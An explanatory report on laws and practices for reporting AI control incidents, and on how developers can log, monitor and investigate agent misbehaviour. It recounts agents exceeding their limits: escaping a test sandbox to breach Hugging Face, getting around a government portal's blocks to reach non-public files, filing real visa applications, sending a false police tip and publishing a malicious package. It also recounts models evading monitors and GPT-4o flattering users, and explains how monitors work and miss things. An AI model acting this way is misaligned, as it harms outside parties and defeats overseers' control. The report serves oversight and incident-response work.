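The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report is short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This is enough for an office to decide whether to ask questions or send help, but not to work out a cause. The statute also has no general rule on activity logs. This matters most for the fourth kind of incident, because without a record of what the model told its overseers and what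 it was actually doing, a developer would have trouble knowing that it had anything to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but sets a shorter reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers.

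There was no federal equivalent in mid-September 2026, when the broadcaster CNA reported that no US law generally required developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it had done concrete harm. Older laws cover parts of the problem. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October, so this rule may soon apply to it. But the rule is better suited to a company whose systems an agent has entered than to the company that was running the agent.

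Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes what the White House did in October after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for labs to alert federal officials. That process will have to specify which events count and what engineers must keep, because the demand for immediate disclosure doesn't. Congress also has proposals, including a Senate bill, described by The Vanguard USA, that would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

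The table lists these duties alongside the voluntary federal practices discussed below. Legislators changed the EU and New York rules in 2026, so developers should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Any use of a high-risk system | Continuous logging | Provider and deployer keep the logs | Events relevant to risk, monitoring after sale and operation | As the purpose requires, at least six months |
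| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where it happened | First report may be incomplete; full report follows | No separate period for reports; Article 19 covers the logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root cause, related near misses | Five years under the Code |
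| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, plain description, whether internal use | No general period for logs |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | State office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why it qualifies, plain description | No general period for logs |
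| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | None fixed; public details as early as feasible | Affected parties; NIST and NSA; the public where appropriate | Unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | As long as the investigation needs |

In the EU, California and New York, the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when someone at the company knows about it. If a 15-day rule had covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic would probably have met it, because according to Hoefer the company told the police soon after it detected the tip. The police still complained of a delay of about two months.

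### The key practices of October 2026

Before October, official definitions fitted this sort of event badly. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued to NIST that the federal definition of a security incident doesn't suit an agent that does harm in a system it has permission to access, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

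The agencies responded with the "control incident". In a cybersecurity incident, as National Law Review explains their distinction, an information system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's servers. The agencies' examples go well beyond computing and include moving physical machinery without authority and making unauthorised payments. (They write "super intelligence" throughout, because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, ExecutiveGov reports.)

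The visa applications submitted by Anthropic's model show how the agencies' definition of a control incident works. The company had given the model a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it 20 times across May and August. The operator may have left the limit to the practice environment implicit, but the definition covers implicit limits. The act was "uninstructed", since neither Anthropic nor an attacker had directed it. The remaining question is whether it was "significant". The applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them, but the model had repeatedly entered a live government process. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right. If a network rule had blocked the real website, the same attempt would have been a control near miss.

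The definition leaves out agents that follow an attacker's instructions, which the TechRadar contributor calls a blind spot. Hoefer defends the exclusion, arguing that these incidents have different causes from the ones the definition covers, even if they make similar headlines. He is right about the causes, and a developer will need a different fix for each kind, but its log has to cover both.

The practices include monitoring from the model down to the network. According to National Law Review's summary, the logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including its tool calls and reasoning. Agents should have no access to the logs or the monitors. In one respect this goes further than any of the statutes, because it accounts for the risk that the agent itself might alter the record.

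After an incident, operators should preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), the environment, and the sandbox and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. They should also keep the actions and tool calls that a control rejected, such as the refused command in the shipping company's invoicing software. A team that stored only completed actions would have lost that record.

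The stated purpose of much of this is to inform the decision to restart. Before agents resume work, operators should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's run against them, and document the decision and the remaining risk. A replay requires the original sequence of actions, the tools' replies and an environment close enough to the original for the result to be meaningful, which a written summary of the incident can't provide. The practices don't specify how many days to keep any of these records, so the operator has to decide.

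NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. The workshop slides describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Under the key practices, which cover both, operators should first meet their legal duties and notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its final target. They should also give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts. Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA come next, and should concentrate on the agent's unauthorized actions and the reasons for them, rather than only on which system it compromised.

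All of this is voluntary, and the document is expressly not legal advice. National Law Review's account nonetheless predicts that courts, insurers and customers will treat it as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. Lawyers who sell compliance advice wrote that account, but the prediction is plausible because a court judging a developer's care will look for some official standard. The standard may also grow, as MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a second part of its general incident-response guidance, for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

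### The Hugging Face breach against the thresholds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified EU authorities. But California officials said the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

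The wording of SB 53 easily rules out the first three kinds of incident, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It exempts tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, but the agents got past OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking ability, which isn't obviously such a test. However, the clause requires deceptive techniques against the developer, and exploiting a software flaw may not be one. It also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute. The officials' reading is therefore defensible, although it shows that little of the statute applies to an agent that breaks out and harms only computers.

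New York will use the same definition, so if the breach were repeated in 2027, it would probably go unreported there too. The state's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

In the EU, the Act's definition still requires serious harm, and it isn't clear that an intrusion into one company's servers qualifies. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better because it covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI's notice doesn't prove that it had a duty to send one, since a company under public scrutiny may prefer to notify and let the authority decide. GovAI points out that, after a notice, the EU regime requires neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

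Under the agencies' definition, the breach was clearly a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and compromised the limits of their task. It was also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

The same breach therefore fell below one regime's threshold, prompted a notice under another and clearly met a definition that is not legally binding. A developer that had built its incident log around SB 53 would have had no reason to record it.

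### What a log built to a threshold leaves out

The breach was at least reported in the newspapers. If the agents had found the same way out of the sandbox but a network rule had stopped them at the last step, California, New York and the EU would not have required a report of that event on its own. The developer could still have learned nearly as much from it as from the real breach, because it would have revealed the same weakness and the same behaviour without harming Hugging Face. A log that records events only when harm passes a threshold would omit it.

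It also misses much of what happens in tests. CNA notes that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. Yet the best-known events of 2026 arose in testing. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares the summer's disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and finds that, on the public accounts, none of the events occurred in ordinary commercial use. In the British case, an agent created several fake accounts to make its proposed code look popular, then messaged real people to get them to run it. The project's maintainer refused the code. Eurasia Review reports that investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions across the affected runs and found no resulting harm. A reporting requirement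 limited to realised harm would therefore have covered none of them.

The strongest evidence for keeping test records comes from Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached real organisations' systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Staff could not have known in advance to keep those three runs, because the tests were set up wrongly and they believed the models were working offline. If Anthropic had kept only runs already classed as incidents, it would not have had these three to find.

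A log that records only incidents above a reporting threshold is no better for research, because in most years it has hardly any entries. A developer with no incidents on file for California may have had few incidents that year, or a dozen escapes in which nobody was hurt.

### The case for narrow duties

The legal thresholds are not necessarily too high, because legislators have to consider burdens that a developer writing its own log does not.

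One reason for a narrow reporting trigger is that officials could miss the rare serious report among many minor ones. If a control refuses some action in 1% of the web-browsing agent's 100,000 monthly runs, a law that made every refusal reportable would produce 1,000 reports a month from that product alone. At half an hour each, reviewing them would occupy about three officials full time, and most would describe an agent that tried a wrong password and gave up. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside companies, where staff must sort through large numbers of alerts and the work grows with the system. Sorting is even harder for a regulator, which sees the report without the surrounding logs.

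A fixed cost is also a heavier burden for small companies relative to their size. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's amending law give this as a reason for extending the relief small firms receive to slightly larger ones. The argument is weaker for frontier developers, who are few and rich, but a rule about near misses might also come to cover other companies.

Liability is another argument for narrow reporting duties. CNA puts the maximum fine under California's law at $1 million per violation, and a company facing such a fine needs to know, within days and on incomplete facts, whether it must report. It can establish whether someone died, but whether an event could foreseeably have become an incident is a matter of opinion, and a prosecutor may disagree a year later. Under a broad duty, companies would respond by reporting everything or by asking their lawyers to word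 the internal entries. Narrow duties aren't always as clear as their defenders promise, as the fourth clause of SB 53 shows, but a broad duty backed by fines would require many more such judgements.

These are good arguments about what a developer must send to the government, but much weaker ones about what it should record internally. An internal entry for a near miss takes a few minutes to write and creates no work for officials, and the Code of Practice already presumes that signatories can supply such data. A developer can therefore log every control incident and near miss, then use the statutory definition to select which entries to report. A field in each entry states which legal thresholds it meets, who decided this and when. If the law changes or an official disagrees, the company can apply the new test to the old entries.

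The liability argument partly holds. A candid internal record may state what failed and when engineers knew it, and Hoefer observes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. The key practices do not cover legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, so following them does not give a record that protection. A developer that keeps records of near misses accepts some of that risk, but deleting them would destroy evidence of the controls that worked, which it may need when a court asks whether it took reasonable care.

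## Choosing what to log to detect unsafe behaviour in time

A developer can log an incident only after someone has found it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found several incidents weeks or months late. In each case the company already had a record of what its agent had done, but no person or software had checked it for signs of harm in time. A detection plan therefore has to specify who or what will read each field, and how soon.

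### From a run to a decision

The developer of the web-browsing agent wants to catch unauthorised form submissions. The software that runs the agent logs one line when the agent proposes a step and another when the step finishes or a control refuses it. The proposal line matters most here, because a line written after the form has been sent comes too late for anyone to stop it.

A fast screen then checks the proposed step. It may be a fixed rule, such as a list of police and hospital websites, or a small classifier, and it can block the step, flag it or let it through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built for its test environments that summer. When a model tries to break out of the environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking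 suits actions that are almost never legitimate, because each false alarm stops somebody's work.

For everything else, a flag sends the run to a slower model, which reads the whole run along with the instruction and the permission settings. This check can take minutes, so it can notice, for example, that the customer asked for a price and the agent placed an order. Other software searches across runs once a day to find problems that look harmless in any single run, such as forty customers' agents each sending one enquiry to the same small hospital.

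Human reviewers then merge the remaining flags that concern the same event, put the most serious and recent at the top, and confirm or dismiss each one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. Those flags concerned the quality of training tasks rather than an agent's misconduct, but reviewers would probably make the same mistake with any long queue of mostly false alarms. If reviewers record their name and reason with each dismissal, a second person can recheck some of these decisions.

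Someone also needs the authority to act before all the facts are known. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of old test runs that began on 23 July. On the first day, staff saw transcripts in which Claude, the company's model, might have reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. They stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three break-ins the next day.

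### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a day, and 10 of those runs are harmful. A fast screen catches 90% of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. If each flag took ten minutes to review, the developer would need more than 200 people reviewing flags full time.

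A second screen then rereads the flagged runs, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. This leaves a queue of 108 runs, of which about 8, or roughly one in 13, are harmful. Two or three people can read that many in a day, but 2 of the 10 harmful runs never reach them.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the two screens' mistakes are unrelated. The first screen flagged the 10,000 harmless runs because they resemble harmful ones, so the second screen will probably do worse on them than on ordinary runs. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, human reviewers will have 1,000 false alarms to read. The developer should therefore test the second screen on the first one's output. Giving the two screens different evidence also helps. For example, the fast one might receive only the command and the web address, while the slow one receives the instruction and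 the whole run.

Reading a random 1% of runs is a poor alternative for this purpose. It means reading 100,000 runs a day, with about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of including at least one of the 10 harmful runs. If 10 harmful runs occur every day, the chance of having read at least one rises to about a half after a week, but a harmful run that happens only once has a 1% chance of being read. Random reading is still the best way to find behaviour that nobody built a screen for, and it helps estimate how much the screens miss.

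The effect of a 0.1% false-alarm rate also depends on whether the rate applies to each run or each action. If the screen checks each action and a run has 50 actions, it interrupts about 5% of harmless runs, or roughly 500,000 a day.

The detection objective for unauthorised forms allowed 5% misses. If a second screen checks only what the first one flags, and each catches 90% of the unauthorised forms it checks, together they miss 19%. To meet the objective, each would have to catch about 97.5%, and loosening a screen that much usually produces more false alarms. The developer can tolerate a higher false alarm rate if a field in the log reduces the number of runs to screen. Of its 100,000 monthly runs, 20,000 submit a form, or about 670 a day. A screen applied only to those runs can wrongly flag about 3% of the harmless ones and stay within the limit of 20 false alarms a day. Adding a yes-or-no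 field for "submitted a form" may therefore improve detection here more than months of work on a better classifier.

### Working back from the harm

A developer can decide which fields to log, and how quickly to read them, by starting from the last moment when someone could still prevent or limit the harm.

The time available to detect unsafe behaviour can be short. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise when it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A nightly review would have come too late to protect any of them. A check before the upload could have prevented the harm, and an alert within ten minutes might have protected some of the systems.

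But the first connection to a public address was a much earlier signal that something was wrong, because the test machines should have had no internet access. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the assessment Anthropic published in September, so an engineer alerted at the first outside connection might have had hours to end the run. This signal came from the destination of each connection, which is easy to record and requires no judgement about what the model intended.

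That field is much less useful when the task allows internet access. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal model research public spending on medicine, and the agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Visiting a health statistics website was part of the job. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent met repeated blocks and got around them before it reached non-public files, which looked different from ordinary research. To see this pattern, a monitor needs both the agent's requests and the website's responses, recorded in order. An alert after the third or fourth refusal could have come in time.

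The false tip to the Philadelphia police gave a monitor even less information to work with. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that compared each action with the written rules would probably have let the tip through. To catch it, the log needed a field for the type of recipient, and the monitor needed a rule that no test may send anything to a police force. The monitor also had to check the form before the agent submitted it, because a single submission did the damage.

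In all three cases, the monitor needs information about what the task permits. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, and to run them continuously over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. When staff tested new monitors on the old transcripts, they found that those relying on the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. The live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. So a monitor needs some facts that the model didn't write, such as addresses and error messages.

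Conventional security tools may miss what goes on in the model's reasoning. Participants in NIST's May workshop also discussed how to contain an agent, ExecutiveGov reports. An agent may have access to several tools and services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. An on-call engineer therefore needs to know which credentials the agent was using to be able to revoke them. The log should identify these credentials without storing the passwords.

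A developer might end up with something like this:

| Harm to stop | Last useful moment | First reader | Telling fields | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report or order to an outside body | Before submission | Software, on every form | Recipient, form contents, scope of the task | Block the form |
| Test agent reaches real systems | Minutes after the first outside connection | Software, then the on-call engineer | Destination addresses, permitted network, credentials in use | End the run and revoke the credentials |
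| Agent works around a website's refusals | After the first few refusals | Slower model | Requests and responses, in order | Pause the run until a person reads it |
| Many agents burden one small website | Hours to days | Daily search across runs | Account, recipient, time | Limit the traffic and warn the site |
| New model often ignores its limits | Before release | Evaluation staff | Model version, task, blocked and completed actions | Delay the release |

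### Months between event and discovery

A long delay can occur before or after the developer discovers an event, and the two kinds of delay need different remedies. A record should therefore give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notice to those affected. Hoefer similarly finds at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case.

The dates below, all in 2026, come from Anthropic, the Philadelphia police, and emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

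| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 in a hacking test | January | August | By 9 September | About seven months | Under six weeks |
| Anthropic: three organisations entered in hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest | 3 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 55 days | About 29 days |
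| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster detection would have removed most of the delay. The police say they heard on 7 October, while ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account of the company's report, puts the notice on 8 October, after technical checks.

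OpenAI's case is different, because about a third of the 84 days came after its security team had documented the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company explained that it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Unlike a better monitor, a rule requiring a first notice within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened those four weeks.

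More delay followed after OpenAI sent the notice. OpenAI emailed it to the inbox where the public reports security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. A developer that expects its agents to interact with outside systems should find out whom to phone at the affected organisation, and record when someone there confirmed receipt.

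By contrast, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article by The Next Web, describes an incident with a quick response. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The way in stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the company had measured only its response time, the result would have looked excellent because it left out the weeks before the tip.

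Anthropic says the cases in its October report "had minimal real-world impact", and the false tip went to spam and never reached investigators. But late discovery also lets the same behaviour happen again. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered its incidents involving government systems in late September. One of its models had already submitted real visa applications in May and again in August. If someone had read the May transcripts in May, the company could have fixed the test before August.

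### Missing or unread?

Better logging would have helped little in these four cases, because the records existed. Anthropic could quote the false tip, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company used the transcript to judge whether the model had meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. In July, Anthropic said the measures that could have helped included monitoring its evaluation logs in real time and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

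At the time, the company monitored a few high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The four incidents in hacking tests involved seven runs. A 1% sample, for example, would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Even then, to detect the problem, the review would have had to look for signs of the real internet in tests that everyone believed were offline.

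The affected organisations were mostly unaware too, both in the July disclosure and in other cases. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip in their website's records after the company told them about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. So a developer can't take outsiders' silence as a sign that its agents did nothing to them.

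The four cases of unread records show that reading was a serious weakness at these companies, but the logs may also have been incomplete. A retrospective review can find an incident only if a record of it has survived, so incidents with no record could not have appeared in the table.

NIST's report on monitoring deployed systems criticises how news coverage determines which incidents people monitor. The criticism also applies to the two companies, which both began their big reviews after the Hugging Face breach.

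### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's July review of some 141,000 runs took only about a day because AI agents did the searching, but they missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across the set, which contained the January incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The search would have been easier if each run's log had included a field for whether the run could reach the internet. That field has to come from observed network traffic. These runs were described as offline in both the test settings and the prompt, so a search using a field copied from either would have missed them.

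Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

A first screen that flags 1.9% works well for an old archive, because a model does the second reading and the results aren't urgent. It would be unusable if people had to read its output, and too slow if someone needed to stop a run. The scan could also look for contact with the outside, a precondition of harm, without having to recognise harm itself. That makes it less likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

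Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the scan would find others. A search that caught 70% of such incidents would recover all four about a quarter of the time. The result also doesn't show whether the scan would find milder events. ITmedia reports that the review began with tests that should have been offline and later expanded to include tests that use live websites. The false police tip became known on 28 September, 19 days after Anthropic published the result of the wider search.

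OpenAI's review was larger still; the company says it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reviews this large can turn up more cases than people can read in time. Mother Jones relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, most of them not public and not known to have caused tangible harm. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is uncertain. Reading 30,000 cases at half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, or about a year for eight people. Unless the companies rank the cases well, they may not find the next serious incident until 2027.

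A retrospective search therefore supplements live screening by letting developers check for things that nobody had thought to check for when the run took place. To get that benefit regularly, a developer would have to schedule the searches, say once a quarter and after each newly discovered kind of incident, rather than wait for another company to report a problem.

Until live monitoring is good enough, a developer can also reduce what the monitoring has to detect. After the October disclosures, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, because a model without web access can't show how it would behave online. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the alternative is to learn about a police tip ten weeks later.

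### What people report and what developers promise

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in those services. Sidhu and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic gaps in automated coverage. The share may be quite different for unsafe behaviour, because "production incidents" usually include outages and slow or broken responses, which users notice at once. The figure also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors found.

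For about a month in 2025, three separate technical failures made Claude's answers noticeably worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks didn't catch them right away and that Anthropic identified them after numerous complaints from users. People are good at reporting problems that spoil their own work, but they are much less likely to report a form that an agent sent to someone else, or its visit to a statistics server that kept working normally.

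Complaints are most useful when the developer can connect them to a run. The engineer at the shipping company could write to the developer about a refused command because she knew the time of the incident and the account involved. A hospital that receives a strange enquiry has neither detail. If the agent's messages carried a run number and a contact address, the hospital could contact the developer, who could match the complaint to the right log entry. Outside reports also need to enter the same queue as automated flags, because otherwise they wait in a support inbox while safety staff read false alarms.

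Leading developers' public descriptions of their monitoring and reporting practices vary a lot. In Sidhu and colleagues' survey of 11 published safety frameworks, six explicitly described monitoring outputs. The other five, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, were ambiguous or made a general commitment without explaining how it worked. Seven described monitoring users, and six included a channel for people outside the company to report problems. Eight included bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Only four clearly described a way for employees to escalate concerns.

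These are counts of what companies have written down, which can reveal little about how well they detect unsafe behaviour, as the events of 2026 show. The survey marks Anthropic's framework as clear on output monitoring, reporting channels and incident response, yet the company took 72 days to find the police tip. The survey didn't set out to measure detection, and it covers monitoring after release. The incidents in hacking tests, the Medicare breach and the police tip all came from internal work or tests, mostly with the usual safeguards off.

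An overseer who reads only a developer's policy on deployed products will learn nothing about the test and training runs that caused most of the trouble. It would be more useful to ask what share of all test and training runs the developer monitors with software while they are in progress, what that software is set to detect, and who can stop a run at night.

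## Deciding what evidence an incident investigation will need

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd requests linked to an internal software repository. By 17:37, staff had begun stopping the cybersecurity test that produced them. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing yet connected the alert with the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier. Staff made the connection on 20 July, and on 26 August the company published its explanation of what its agents had done and why.

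The alert was good enough evidence for stopping a test, because staff could restart the test if they were wrong. It was not nearly enough to explain what had triggered it, because different causes can produce the same alert. Investigators need evidence that distinguishes between those causes.

When the web-browsing agent submitted a port's inspection form, the monitor raised an alarm because no instruction, setting or approval covered the submission. The cause could be a vague instruction from the customer, such as "sort this out with the port", or a notice on the port's website telling visitors to send all questions through that form. The software around the model may instead have lost the customer's "read only" setting, or training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means. Each cause needs a different fix, but the detection log described earlier could help identify only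 the first two, because it holds the instruction and the last page the agent read but not the model version or the text the software passed to the model.

So an investigation needs its own objective:

> Within ten working days of a confirmed submission to a public body, the head of safety decides whether to change the default settings, the software around the model, the filter on web pages or the training. For each cause that would require a different fix, the file must contain a record that could rule it out.

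The second sentence does most of the work, because people tend to collect evidence for the explanation they already favour.

### System, context and cognition

A developer can start listing the possible causes with the framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan present in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The framework traces an agent's failure through three groups of factors. They borrowed the idea from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from an unsafe act to the conditions around it, the supervision and the organisation.

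*System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a run: the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent read. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent responded to these factors, at one of four steps: observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. Ezell and his co-authors use the cognitive labels to generate hypotheses, without claiming that an agent thinks as a person does.

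Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions need recurring bills (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (execution).

A cognitive error is the closest of the three to the harm, but it arises from the other two, so an investigation that stops there is unsatisfying. "The agent misunderstood the form" may be true, but a developer can only fix the misunderstanding by changing the training, prompt, software or circumstances that led to it.

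Applied to the port's inspection form, the framework gives an investigator these hypotheses to test:

| Factor | What may have happened | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: training | Training rewarded finished tasks, including those finished through unrequested forms | Training transcripts and their rewards; the change log for the model | An earlier version without that training sends such forms as often |
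| System: system prompt | A standing instruction encouraged the use of forms | The exact prompt in force that day | Reruns without the line go the same way |
| System: scaffolding | The software lost the "read only" setting | The setting appears in the software's input but not in the model's | The setting appears in the model's input |
| Context: task | The instruction was vague | The instruction and the conversation before it | The instruction clearly asked for reading only |
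| Context: tools | The site's search was broken, so the form was the only route left | Error messages and the state of the page before the submission | The search worked and returned the answer |
| Context: information | The page told visitors to ask by form | A copy of the page as the agent received it | The copy has no such text |
| Cognition: observation | The agent overlooked a warning that the form books a visit | The warning is in the model's input, and nothing later takes account of it | The agent's reasoning refers to the warning |
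| Cognition: understanding | The agent treated the form as a way to ask a question | A question typed into the "reason for inspection" box | A proper request for an inspection |
| Cognition: decision | The agent recognised the form as a booking and sent it anyway | Reasoning that weighs the choice | Reasoning and entries that treat the form as an enquiry |
| Cognition: execution | The agent meant to save a draft | The planned action differs from the executed one | The two match |

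More than one row can apply to the same incident. For example, a vague instruction and a misleading page may cause an incident together when each would have been harmless alone. It can also be unclear whether a factor belongs to the system or the context, and Ezell and his co-authors advise putting it in whichever category best suggests a remedy.

They group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. User prompts, outside information and all the information about tools help identify contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, change logs and design documents help identify system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions, along with the log's metadata, help identify all three kinds of factors. So do the system's exact settings and access to the model, mainly because they let an investigator reconstruct the incident. A developer that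 saves only the conversation can therefore describe the agent's mistake in detail but not determine whether a recent update caused it.

OpenAI had this sort of trouble in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o flatter people. According to the paper, the company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators need a change log covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and software for each version to find such a cause, because a transcript of a flattering reply cannot reveal it.

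Tool information is easy to forget because much of it isn't in the agent's log. The paper recommends recording the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, any errors, and how the agent got access. For example, a log of browser screenshots may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. For the port's form, an investigator would want to know whether the customer had already logged in to the port's website, because the form might then have included the company's name without the agent typing it.

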